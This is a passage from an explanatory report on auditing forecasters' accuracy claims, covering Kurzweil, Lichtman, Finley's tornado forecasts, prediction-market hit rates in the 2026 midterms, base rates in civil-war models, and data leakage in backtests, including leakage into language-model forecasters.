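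The researchers also checked how much the raters' mistakes could have distorted the results. If each rater is right with probability *a* and their mistakes are independent, two raters will agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². An agreement rate of 79% then implies that each rater was right about 88% of the time. Correcting for these mistakes raised the 80% in the example above to 84% but made little difference overall. However, raters who read the same news reports may make the same mistakes, and they would then be less accurate than their agreement suggests.

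Hindsight could also have biased the readers, who assigned probabilities for 11 of the documents years after the events. For the other three, all from Stratfor, they assigned them near the start of the forecast period. Those three were about as well calibrated as similar Stratfor documents that the readers had seen after the events, so knowing the outcomes doesn't seem to have inflated the scores.

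### Kurzweil's 86%

Kurzweil's best-known accuracy figure covers the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 of them and graded 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups add up to 127, or 86%. IEEE Spectrum reports that nine months earlier he had counted 108 predictions in the same book and graded 102 as correct or essentially correct, which is 94%.

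Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organized an outside check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He split them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade these in random order on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people made 531 assessments. According to Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), they rated 42% as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false. A second group, on the website Youtopia, was harsher, but its members chose which statements to grade and could see one another's answers.

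Armstrong later did the same for the book's predictions for 2019, this time with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

| Who graded | Year predicted | Number of predictions | Hits | Undecided | Not hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | none | 14% |
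| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

For the nine volunteers, the hit rate rises from 42% to about 48% if the undecided answers are left out, and to 53% if they are counted as hits, still well below 86%.

Predictions that came true late explain little of the gap. Kurzweil graded predictions "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true within a year or two, and without them his score would still be 78%. Armstrong's volunteers also gave predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true.

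Most of the difference seems to come from the meaning of ordinary words. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" by 2009, and he graded this true because makers of image sensors and some other components used them. Rennie cited a 2008 market survey that projected that even in 2015 such chips would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest. Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers "on and around their bodies". He graded this essentially correct, getting close to a dozen by counting the phone, camera and music player in a person's pockets, the computer and printer on the desk, and the several processors inside some of these devices.

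The hit rate also depends on how graders divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, which is a hit rate of 50% if the statements are graded separately but a miss if they are graded as one prediction. Counting a long prediction as right only if every part is right can understate accuracy. If a prediction has four parts, and each has an independent 80% chance of being right, all four will be right only 41% of the time.

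Kurzweil has a reasonable case on several points. He complains that critics pick out a handful of errors and ignore the rest, and his list of 147 predictions addresses that. He also says that critics take his words out of context. For example, his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard referred to devices that make calls, give directions and monitor the body, not just to laptops. Outsiders can also be unaware of recent progress. He writes that in November 2009 some observers thought accurate dictation on a phone was still far off, and a month later a dictation app was the most popular free iPhone app.

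Armstrong told the volunteers not to give ambiguous predictions the benefit of the doubt, which also worked against Kurzweil. The rule is sensible for judging whether someone in 1999 could have used the prediction, but it lowers the score of anyone who writes loosely. Many of the volunteers came from LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, and may have known less than Kurzweil about the latest products.

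Kurzweil's argument about dates is weaker. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. If one passes in 2033, Kurzweil says, he will lose the bet but his vision will still have been "essentially correct", because his critics expected it to take centuries or never happen. That is a fair defense of his general outlook. But he also says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and a four-year delay would matter to an inventor who relied on his dates. An auditor can grade the event and the date separately, and report how late each prediction came true.

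When a forecaster gives a prediction a new date, the record should always keep the old one. Luu notes that Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016, he had changed the date to 2029. The 2001 forecast had a date and a threshold, and it failed.

When Fortune (2017) asked Kurzweil for a failed prediction, he named self-driving cars by 2009. In the same interview, he said that 86% of his 147 predictions "were correct", without mentioning that he had graded them himself or that some were only "essentially" correct.

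The 86% figure therefore depends on Kurzweil's own reading of his predictions, which outside graders didn't share. Armstrong still thought the record for 2009 was good for ten-year predictions and much better than chance. But he gave no figure for chance, and the prediction for 2019 that volunteers rated highest was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

### Lichtman and the popular vote

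Allan Lichtman, a historian at American University, became famous for forecasting Donald Trump's victory in 2016. His system, the "13 Keys", is a list of statements such as "The economy is not in recession during the election campaign". If six or more are false, he predicts that the party holding the White House will lose. News outlets often said that he had correctly predicted every presidential election since 1984.

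Lichtman's record depends on whether the Keys are meant to predict the winner of the popular vote or of the presidency. In 2000 they predicted a win for Al Gore, who won the popular vote but not the presidency. Lichtman counted this as a success, and the 1990 and 1996 editions of his book support him, since both said that the Keys track the popular vote. He also counted 2016 as a success, when the Keys predicted a win for Trump, who won the presidency but lost the popular vote by 2.1 percentage points.

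The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman is Famous for Correctly Predicting the 2016 Election* (2024) argues that Lichtman had not changed his criterion before the vote. In the May 2016 edition of his book, he wrote that the Keys predict only the national popular vote. He repeated that October in the journal *Social Education* that they predict the popular vote, "not the state-by-state tally of Electoral College votes". Others also understood him to be predicting the popular vote. In July, INFORMS (2016), a professional society for operations research, described the Keys as a forecast of who would win the popular vote, and PBS (2016) reported just after the election that he had predicted Trump would win both the popular vote and the Electoral College.

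American University's *Historian's Prediction* (2016), a news story about the forecast, now carries a correction saying the Keys predict the winner of the race, not the popular vote.

Lichtman replied that the popular vote had become irrelevant because Democrats now win millions of surplus votes in New York and California, and that in 2016 he had predicted only who would become president. He pointed to his interview with The Washington Post that September, in which he predicted a Trump victory based on the Keys and did not mention the popular vote. He also listed political scientists who had credited him with a correct call.

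Lichtman later said that he had finished the October article before the interview, which took place on September 21. But the journal's senior editor told The Postrider that Lichtman submitted the article on September 22 and made final edits on October 3 (*Allan Lichtman Says He Changed What the 13 Keys Predicted for 2016*, 2024). Lichtman replied that he could make no substantive changes at that stage, and the editor then deferred to his account.

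Anyone who heard the interview would have thought the forecaster was predicting who would win the presidency, so the public gave him credit in good faith. But his published criterion was still the popular vote, and nobody has found a statement from before the election that changed it. An auditor has to apply one criterion to the whole record, or accept a change only from the date the forecaster announced it.

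In 2024 Lichtman forecast that Kamala Harris would win. Trump won both the presidency and the popular vote, so the forecast was wrong under either rule.

| Rule | 2000 | 2016 | 2024 | Correct since 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular vote throughout | Hit | Miss | Miss | 9 of 11 |
| Presidency throughout | Miss | Hit | Miss | 9 of 11 |
| Popular vote through 2012, presidency from 2016 | Hit | Hit | Miss | 10 of 11 |

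Switching rules adds one correct forecast, which before 2024 was enough to turn a very good record into a perfect one. Lichtman concedes that if he was right about 2016, he was arguably wrong about 2000, but he maintains that Gore would have won Florida if officials had not rejected so many ballots from Black voters. That may be true, but grading the 2000 forecast by who should have won would introduce a third criterion.

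Lichtman also qualified the 2016 forecast, saying Trump was so unusual that he might "snatch defeat from the jaws of victory, despite my system". Lichtman denies that he has ever hedged, but this remark would have given him an explanation if Trump had lost.

Some of the Keys are movable too. One depends on whether the candidate of the party in power is charismatic or a national hero, and another depends on whether the challenger is. Lichtman judged Barack Obama charismatic in 2008 but not in 2012. To test the system rather than its inventor's judgment, an auditor would ask several people to set the Keys separately, before the election, using only the published definitions.

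### Futurists too vague to score

Luu's review shows how often futurists' predictions are too vague to grade. Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing them by reputation for accuracy. Three made enough clear predictions for Luu to calculate a hit rate: Michio Kaku (3%), Kurzweil (7%) and Patrick Dixon (10%). The predictions of John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler were mostly too vague to score. Those of Jacque Fresco and Gerard K. O'Neill mostly concerned a future that hasn't arrived, and Fuller had too few predictions to rate. A ranking by hit rate would put Kaku last and leave out Toffler, whose predictions were too vague to earn a low score.

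These percentages are rougher than Armstrong's because they rest on one person's judgment. Kurzweil's 7% covers a list of his predictions on Wikipedia, so it isn't a regrading of his 86%. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited that list in an article praising Kurzweil's 86% record.

For contrast, Luu included several people remembered for good predictions, but warned that choosing them for that reason could bias the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones.

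## Comparing the score with what no skill would earn

After grading the forecasts, the auditor compares the hit rate with a no-skill baseline. When nearly every question has the same answer, the baseline can be higher than even a good forecaster's score.

### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, made 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike a given district east of the Rocky Mountains in the hours ahead.

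| | Tornado struck | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley said "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley said "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

He was right 2,708 times, or 96.6% of the time. Critics soon pointed out that he would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time, if he had never forecast a tornado.

Finley's forecasts still showed some skill. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of all cases, but in 28% of the cases where he forecast one, which is about 15 times as often. He also warned of 28 of the 51 tornadoes, while someone who always said "no tornado" would have warned of none. The hit rate doesn't reflect this skill because it counts a correct "no tornado" as much as a correct warning, and cases without a tornado outnumbered those with one by 54 to 1.

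The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a better measure in the journal *Science* that same year. Take the share of tornadoes that the forecaster warned of, and subtract the share of quiet cases in which the forecaster raised a false alarm:

Peirce's measure = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52

A perfect forecaster scores 1. Someone who always says "no tornado" scores 0 (0 − 0), and so does someone who always says "tornado" (1 − 1). Random guessing also scores 0 on average, however often the guesser says "tornado", because the guesser is as likely to say it before quiet weather as before a tornado. Peirce derived the formula by imagining that an infallible forecaster answers some of the questions and an ignorant one guesses the rest. His measure is the share that the infallible forecaster would have to answer to produce the real forecaster's table of results. So Finley's record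 looks like that of someone who knew the answer 52% of the time and otherwise guessed, saying "tornado" in about one guess out of 18.

Finley does worse on the skill score based on Brier scores. If "tornado" means 100% and "no tornado" means 0%, his skill score against the base rate is −0.90, because all 95 of his wrong forecasts count as fully certain. Replacing those probabilities with how often a tornado followed each kind of forecast, 28% and 0.9%, raises the skill score to 0.14, though this is slightly generous because nobody knew those frequencies in advance. Finley could tell dangerous weather from safe weather, but yes-or-no forecasts didn't let him say how unsure he was.

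Peirce also suggested weighing the benefit of a correct warning against the harm of a false alarm. Finley raised 72 false alarms for 28 correct warnings, so his warnings were worth acting on if the benefit of a correct one was more than about 2.6 times the harm of a false one, which seems clearly true for a family with a storm cellar.

### Two claims of 98%

After the midterms of November 3, 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both reported that the candidates their markets favored had won 98% of races, according to R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026). A version of Polymarket's figure was circulating the next day. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) attributed it to "a person familiar with the matter" before officials had finished counting the Senate race in Alaska.

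Many of the races were never in doubt. About 270 of the 435 House members won by more than 15 percentage points, and only around 70 won by 5 points or less. R Street Institute points out that the tally included districts such as Nebraska's 3rd and Illinois's 3rd, where the winner's margin was over 50 points and there was little trading.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, separated the easy races from the harder ones by checking whether anyone had published a poll. Pollsters have limited budgets and mostly spend them where the outcome is uncertain. Kalshi's favorites won 99% of the 344 races without polls and 89% of the 210 races with polls. This split is fair because pollsters chose which races to poll before the vote. Sorting races by their final margin would be unfair to the forecaster, because upsets in supposedly safe races are often close.

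Reason's two figures don't add up to 98%:

(344 × 0.99 + 210 × 0.89) ÷ 554 = 0.952

Rounding can shift this by at most half a percentage point. Reason's percentages imply 25 to 29 misses, while a 98% hit rate over the same 554 races would mean 9 to 13. Kalshi and Reason must therefore have counted different races, read the prices at different times, or both.

The summary of *Kalshi prediction markets correctly called 98% of 2026 midterm races*, a Fox News opinion piece (Burguiere, 2026), applies the figure to "tracked federal races". Only 470 House and Senate seats were up for election, according to *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms*, an analysis by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective. So at least 84 of Reason's races must have been for other offices, presumably governor and other statewide posts.

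Those races may not account for the whole gap. If Kalshi's figure covers all 470 federal seats, a 98% hit rate means between 8 and 11 misses. If Reason used the same prices for the same seats, its other 84 races must contain at least 14 misses, or one in six. That is possible in a year of upsets, but it's a lot for a group that probably included many safe statewide offices. Reason may also have used earlier prices. To settle this, an auditor would need both lists of races and the time at which each side read each price.

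If Kalshi did leave out state offices, it left out much of what people were betting on. Races for governor drew $638 million, about 24% of all trading on the 2026 elections on Kalshi and Polymarket, according to figures in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026).

Including every House seat has the opposite problem, because a seat that almost nobody traded counts as much as the Texas Senate race. ACDC found that 80% of Polymarket's markets on the 2026 congressional races had fewer than 100 participating wallets, the accounts from which people trade. When a few dozen traders correctly pick the winner of a safe seat, they show that they know how the district votes, which is weak evidence that crowds with money at stake make good forecasts.

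### A baseline for the midterms

A score of 89% in the 210 polled races may be "a strong showing", as R Street Institute calls it, but that depends on how well a simple rule would have done in the same races.

The simplest rule is to predict that the party that won each seat last time will win it again. Its hit rate depends only on how many seats switch parties. The table compares this rule with a forecaster who is right in 98% of the 435 House seats, missing about nine. The last column gives the share of the rule's mistakes that the forecaster avoided.

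| House seats that change party | Hit rate of the rule | Share of its mistakes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 98% | 0% |
| 20 | 95% | 55% |
| 46 (roughly the number in 2018) | 89% | 80% |

A score of 98% could be no achievement in a quiet year, but it would be a good result in a wave year like 2018 or 2026. In the 2026 Senate races, Democrats took Republican seats in Texas, Ohio and South Carolina, and the rule would have missed all three. Reuters reports that traders generally expected the Democratic wins in Texas and Ohio but were wrong about South Carolina, where Annie Andrews beat the Republican Darline Graham.

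But it took no special insight to expect a good year for Democrats in 2026, because the polls had pointed to one for months. A fairer baseline would use that information too. An auditor could build it like this:

1. Take the last presidential result in each district, recalculated for the current boundaries, since several states had redrawn their maps.
2. Work out how far the country has moved since then, using the average of national polls on a date fixed in advance.
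3. Shift every district by that amount and name the party that comes out ahead.
4. Where an incumbent is running, add the few points that incumbents have usually gained in recent elections.
5. Score the rule on exactly the races that the exchange counted, using its prices from the same date.

The auditor can turn the rule's predicted margins into probabilities by checking how often the rule picked the winner at each margin in earlier elections. If candidates with a predicted lead of four points won 70% of the time, the rule gives such candidates a 70% chance. The auditor can then calculate Brier scores for the rule and the market, and use them to calculate a skill score instead of just counting how many favorites won.

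Professional election models refine this rule by combining polls with past results and other indicators. The odds from many of these models are free, so they are the baseline that should matter most to a paying customer. In the New York Times analysis mentioned earlier, the markets outperformed the models only near the end of the 2026 race. The Times explains, in the excerpt from Political Wire, that by then "forecasts and polling became stale".

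Under that explanation, traders may have understood the late campaign better than the modelers did, or they may just have had newer information, because a price can change by the minute and a poll takes days. An auditor could separate the two by looking only at the days just after a model was updated with new polls. If the markets were still more accurate on those days, newer information alone would not explain their advantage.

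It's also hard for a market to fall far behind the models, because traders can read the models' forecasts. In September, Yglesias (2026) wrote in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* that the markets "don't seem to add much to polling". He still liked having them as a check on whether the polls had included too many Democrats. But if traders set prices largely by reading the polls, the markets' agreement with the polls is weak evidence that the polls are right.

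### How the choice of date and questions raises the rate

Polymarket's accuracy page gives separate figures for different times before the outcome. In March 2025, the data scientist Alex McCullough calculated that the exchange's hit rate was about 90% a month ahead and 94% four hours ahead.

The figure for four hours ahead may reflect hardly any forecasting, because an exchange usually settles a contract after the result is public. If "four hours ahead" means four hours before settlement, the forecast for an election could be a price from after the television networks had called the race. An auditor should count back from the event instead, for example from when the polls close.

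The figure for one month ahead is less impressive than it looks, because it is suspiciously close to the other one, only four points away. If the events were hard to predict, four weeks of news should improve the hit rate by more than that. McCullough explained that long-running markets include many outcomes that never had much of a chance.

This happens because exchanges often split one question into many contracts. Suppose 20 people are running for a party's nomination, and the exchange offers a yes-or-no contract on each. Someone who answers "no" to all 20 is right 95% of the time without having picked a winner. Now suppose traders give a losing candidate a 60% chance and the winner 30%. They are wrong about those two contracts and right about the other 18. The market's hit rate is 90% even though it failed to predict who would win, which is what most people wanted to know.

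Splitting the nomination into a separate question for each candidate also makes the Brier score look better. Giving each of the 20 candidates a 5% chance scores 0.0475. It is better to treat the nomination as one question and score the probability that traders gave to the winner.

Adding easy questions raises the hit rate just as effectively as splitting hard ones. Kalshi's hit rate was about 95% across Reason's 554 races. If we added 1,000 safe seats in state legislatures and the favorites won 99% of them, the overall hit rate would rise to almost 98%, though the traders would be no better at forecasting a close race.

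A platform's success rate looks much worse when it covers only hard questions. Kalshi's *Political polling is dead long live prediction markets* cites the betting markets of 1884 to 1940, whose favorites in mid-October won 11 of 15 presidential elections, or 73%. Kalshi uses this as evidence that its traders weren't just lucky in 2024, and adds that the odds were close to even in three of the four races the favorites lost. That defense is reasonable, but the closeness of the races also affects the 98% rate from 2026, because a candidate priced at 99 cents should almost never lose.

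The same two problems explain much of the difference between exchanges in Clinton and Huang's Vanderbilt study. A fair ranking would compare the three exchanges only on questions they all offered, at the same hour.

Clinton told DL News that accuracy wasn't really the point of the paper. He and Huang were more interested in whether prices responded to political news, and they found several signs that traders were often responding to one another instead:

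- The exchanges put different prices on the same outcome, and from day to day those prices moved largely independently.
- Contracts on a Democratic win by 6% to 7% and a Republican win by 6% to 7% sometimes rose or fell together, although at most one of them could pay out.
- In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a jump in the price on one day tended to reverse on the next.
- Prices became less efficient in the last two weeks of the campaign, when traders had the most information.

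You can't tell from a hit rate whether a market's price reflected wide opinion or one trader's confidence. On Polymarket, a single trader known as Théo at one point held more than a fifth of the shares that would pay out if Trump won. Trump won, so the market counts as a hit in either case.

An auditor can reduce this noise by averaging each price over several days chosen in advance.

### The case for the markets

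The markets may still have forecast well. Reuters quotes Harry Crane, a professor of statistics at Rutgers University, as saying that they had projected Democratic wins "across the board" in the closing weeks of the 2026 election. *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) reports that they were largely better than late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. In New Jersey's 2025 race for governor, which the Democrat Mikie Sherrill won, the last poll had put her only one point ahead, while bettors saw a much clearer favorite, according to Axios' *New Jersey governor's race* (2025).

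These examples are selected, and others show the opposite. The statistics blog post *How good are election prediction markets?* recalls that in 2022 the polls were very accurate on average, while the markets predicted a Republican wave that never came. It argues that markets give reasonable results overall in major races. It also warns that forecasts for races in the same national election tend to be wrong together, so even hundreds of races provide little evidence about which method is better.

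Markets cover far more contests than pollsters do, including 344 races that Reason found had no polls. In those races, a reader could have looked up how the district usually votes, but a market price is quicker to check and may also reflect local news, such as a scandal.

The best argument for the markets is their calibration. A 98% hit rate is misleading if readers think it describes close races, but the prices themselves weren't misleading. From a price of 99 cents in a safe district and 55 cents in a close one, readers could see which forecast to rely on.

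An auditor could check the calibration of Kalshi's prices in Reason's 210 polled races, where the favorites lost about 23 times. If the favorites' average price was 89 cents, a well-calibrated market should produce about that many losses. If it was 95 cents, only 10 or 11 favorites should have lost, and the traders were overconfident. So the most useful number Kalshi could add to its 98% figure is the average price of the favorites included in it.

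Calibration tends to be worst at the extremes. *How good are election prediction markets?* says that markets consistently give very unlikely events too high a probability, which matches the favorite-longshot bias that Bürgi and colleagues found on Kalshi. One likely reason is that correcting these prices brings little profit. A trader who is sure that a candidate priced at 3% will lose has to tie up 97 cents, perhaps for months, to earn 3 cents. This error hardly matters in a safe House race, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the chance of a coup is 3% or 0.3%.

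### Rare events

Governments and aid agencies want warnings of civil wars, coups and collapsing states, and developers of warning models often report accuracy of 80% or more. Like tornadoes, these events are so rare that someone who never predicts one will nearly always be right.

Suppose that civil war breaks out in 1% of country-years (one country observed for one year). A model has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it raises an alarm before 80% of the wars. It also has a specificity of 80%, meaning that it stays silent in 80% of the peaceful cases. In 10,000 country-years:

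- There are 100 wars, and the model raises an alarm before 80 of them.
- There are 9,900 peaceful cases, and the model raises an alarm in 1,980 of them.
- Of the 2,060 alarms, 80 are right, which is 3.9%.

The model's hit rate is 80%, lower than the 99% for always predicting peace. But like Finley, the model has real skill, and its score of 0.60 on Peirce's measure is higher than his. Its alarms are right far less often than Finley's, which were right 28% of the time. This is mainly because it raises alarms in 20% of quiet cases, while he did so in under 3%. When an event is rare, most cases are quiet, so even a modest false alarm rate produces many false alarms. For half of its alarms to be right, this model would need a specificity of about 99.2%.

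The share of alarms that are right is called precision. Recall is another name for sensitivity, the share of events that the model caught. With b as the base rate:

Precision = (recall × b) ÷ (recall × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

The best-known models of this kind come from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), by Jack Goldstone and colleagues, presented its leading model. The model used only four variables, including the type of government and the infant mortality rate, and distinguished countries heading for instability from stable ones two years ahead with over 80% accuracy.

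Goldstone and colleagues got that figure from a sample that matched each country about to become unstable with three that stayed stable. Epidemiologists study rare diseases this way, and the method is sound for finding which conditions come before a crisis, but it makes crises far more common in the sample than in the world. The table shows how a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity performs as the base rate falls.

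| Base rate | Hit rate of always predicting stability | Hit rate of the model | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (one in four, as in the sample) | 75% | 80% | 57% |
| 2% | 98% | 80% | 8% |
| 1% | 99% | 80% | 4% |

In the matched sample, the model beats the no-skill baseline and most of its alarms are right, but neither is true of the same model across all the world's countries.

Gary King and Langche Zeng had raised this problem with the task force's earlier models in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (2001). They found that the task force had not properly corrected for how it chose its cases, so the probabilities it reported were too high and its claims about forecasting performance were exaggerated. They also thought the task force's data were the best available, and showed that the correction was simple.

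In a sample with one crisis for every three stable cases, the odds of a crisis are 1 to 3. At a 1% base rate, they are 1 to 99, which is 33 times lower. To make the correction, the analyst divides the model's odds by 33. A country that the model puts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 33, a probability of about 3%. A country at 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which become 4 to 33, or about 11%. The ranking of the countries doesn't change, but an official would probably respond differently to a risk of 11% than to one of 80%.

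A model with a precision of 4% can still be useful. Out of about 160 countries, it would list 33 each year, and about 80% of new crises would occur in those 33. An intelligence agency with few analysts could use the list to decide where to send them. Goldstone and colleagues tested their model in roughly this way. They ranked all countries for each year from 1995 to 2004, and most of the crises occurred in the highest-ranked fifth. But a country's presence on the list would not be enough reason to evacuate an embassy there. By Peirce's reasoning, acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit of being ready for a real crisis is at least about 25 times the harm of a false alarm.

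Precision and recall have to appear together, because a developer can improve either one by changing the threshold at which the model raises an alarm. If the threshold is very low, the model catches every crisis by raising an alarm for every country. A model with a very high threshold might raise one correct alarm in ten years and have a precision of 100%. The no-skill baseline for precision is the base rate, since that is how often random alarms would be right.

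Many researchers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that ended in crisis than to a randomly chosen case that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't depend on the base rate. When crises are rare, a model can therefore have an AUC of nearly 0.9 and still be wrong in 24 alarms out of 25. Studies have reported even higher AUCs for some civil war models, partly because the training data contained information about the outcomes used to test them.

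Precision can't be worked out from an accuracy figure alone. The auditor should ask for the four counts that Finley's critics had: correct alarms, false alarms, missed events and correct predictions of no event. These counts should cover every country, not just a matched sample, and should use the threshold at which somebody would act.

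## Checking that the model had not seen the answers

A model can beat a sensible baseline without any ability to forecast if information about the outcomes reached it before the test. To rule this out, an auditor first sorts the forecasts behind a score into three kinds of record:

- In a fit to past data, the developer used the outcomes to build the model, so the score shows only how well the model describes events that the developer already knew about.
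- In a backtest, the developer tries to keep the outcomes of some past events away from the model and then tests it on them.
- In a live record, the developer published each forecast before the event.

Only a live record rules out leakage, because its forecasts are made before the outcomes are known. A fit to past results is the weakest evidence of the three, because anyone who tries enough rules will find one that matches the past. Suppose someone tests 1,000 yes-or-no rules that have nothing to do with politics on ten past elections. Each rule has a one in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average about one of them will have a perfect record by chance.

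### Norpoth's Primary Model

Helmut Norpoth, a political scientist at Stony Brook University, forecasts US presidential elections with a formula he calls the Primary Model. It uses the candidates' results in early primaries and voters' tendency to turn against a party that has long held the White House. *Trump is Likely Next President, Political Science Professor Predicts* (Stony Brook University, March 2016) gave the model an accuracy rate of 96.1% for elections since 1912.

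The 96.1% is evidently 25 correct out of the 26 elections from 1912 to 2012. Norpoth (2016), in *Primary Model Predicts Trump Victory*, explains that he estimated the model on those same 26 elections, and that it got only 1960 wrong. He introduced the model in 1996, so he knew who had won the first 21 of them when he built it.

The table separates the elections that came before the model from those that Norpoth called in advance.

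| Elections | Kind of record | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 to 1992 | Fit to past data | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| 1996 to 2024 | Live | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| All | Mixed | 25 of 29 (86%) |

Someone flipping a coin would get at least five of eight right more than a third of the time.

Like Lichtman, Norpoth changed what his model predicts. In 2016 he forecast that Trump would win 52.5% of the two-party popular vote, but Trump lost the popular vote. *Primary Model Predicts Trump Re-Election* (Norpoth, 2020) counted electoral votes instead and reported 25 correct predictions out of 27. But Norpoth applied the new rule to the whole record, which made the 2016 prediction correct and the 2000 prediction wrong. These two changes cancel out, so the counts in the table are the same under either rule.

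The model's probabilities were less accurate than its hit rate suggests. It gave Barack Obama an 88% chance in 2012 and Trump 87% in 2016 and 91% in 2020. In 2024 it gave Joe Biden 75%, and Norpoth kept that figure for Kamala Harris when she replaced him. Judged by who became president, these four forecasts have a Brier score of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

Norpoth blamed the 2020 miss on events after his forecast, above all the pandemic. That explanation is reasonable, but later events can upset any forecast made before an election. A developer who fits a model to past elections already knows how each year's surprises turned out.

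Norpoth did publish the more modest count. According to Hungarian Conservative's *Primary Model Gives President Biden 75 Per Cent Chance for Victory* (2024), the model's website stated that it had been right in five of seven elections since 1996. But the site's archive of forecasts went back only to 2008, so an auditor would need the original publications for the earlier three. Norpoth also mentions "slight modifications" to the model since 1996, so even the live forecasts didn't all come from the same formula.

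### Filling gaps in civil war data

A careful backtest is better evidence than a fit, but researchers can leak the answers into a backtest without noticing. In 2016, David Muchlinski and three colleagues reported in *Political Analysis* that a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, predicted the outbreak of civil war much better than logistic regression, the usual statistical method. Other papers reported similar advantages for machine learning.

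Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, tried to reproduce this work for *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023). They found leakage in all four papers they examined that claimed machine learning was superior. When they corrected the errors, the new methods did not perform substantively better than decades-old logistic regression models.

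In Muchlinski's paper, the leak came from the treatment of missing data. It can happen like this:

1. The researchers have a table with one row for each country and year. The columns hold facts such as economic growth, and one column records whether a civil war began.
2. Many entries are missing, so a program estimates them from the rest of the table, a step called imputation. The program may use every column, including the one about war.
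3. Only then do the researchers split the table into training rows, from which the model learns, and test rows, on which they score it.
4. Some growth figures in the test rows now depend on whether a war began. The researchers hide the war column from the model, but it can recover part of the answer from those figures.

Filling gaps this way can reveal the outcome even when a variable is only weakly related to it. Suppose growth averages 1% in years when a war begins and 2% in other years, with a standard deviation of three percentage points in both groups. A model that used the true figures would rank a war year as riskier than a peaceful one only about 59% of the time. But suppose all the growth figures in the test data are missing, and the program fills each gap with the average for rows that had the same outcome. Every war year then gets exactly 1% and every peaceful year exactly 2%,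 so the model can tell them apart perfectly.

To avoid this, researchers should split the table first, then fill the gaps in the test rows without using those rows' outcomes. Someone in 1995 forecasting wars for 1996 would have had to fill gaps this way, because the outcomes were not yet known.

### How language models can see the answers

An auditor can inspect every column of a civil war table, but nobody outside the developer can check all the training data of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, because the data include much of the internet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which outcomes can reach such a model during a backtest.

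A model's training data may extend past its stated cutoff, the date after which the developer says the model has no information. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues asked this model when Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. They then told it that its cutoff was November 2023 and asked again, and it gave the correct date, November 15. They don't treat this as proof that the training data ran past October, because newspapers had discussed a possible visit that month and the model could have guessed the day. But the first answer shows that an auditor can't establish what a model's training data covers just by asking the model.

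A model can also see the answers through search. Many AI forecasters look up news before answering, and in a backtest the developer limits the search to pages from before a given date. But the search engine may have the wrong date for a page, or the page's owner may have updated it since then. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limiting the results to January through September 2024. One result, dated January 14, mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced that October.

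Even correctly dated pages can reveal later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about US politics, including one on how the Electoral College works. Few people would have connected that date with the Electoral College before the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Reading these results gives the model evidence that something political will happen on January 6.

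The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021: "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026. The researcher can only use questions with known answers, and in 2025 the only answer anyone could know was "no". A model that can work out when the test is taking place can therefore answer correctly without any information about the queen's health. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another.

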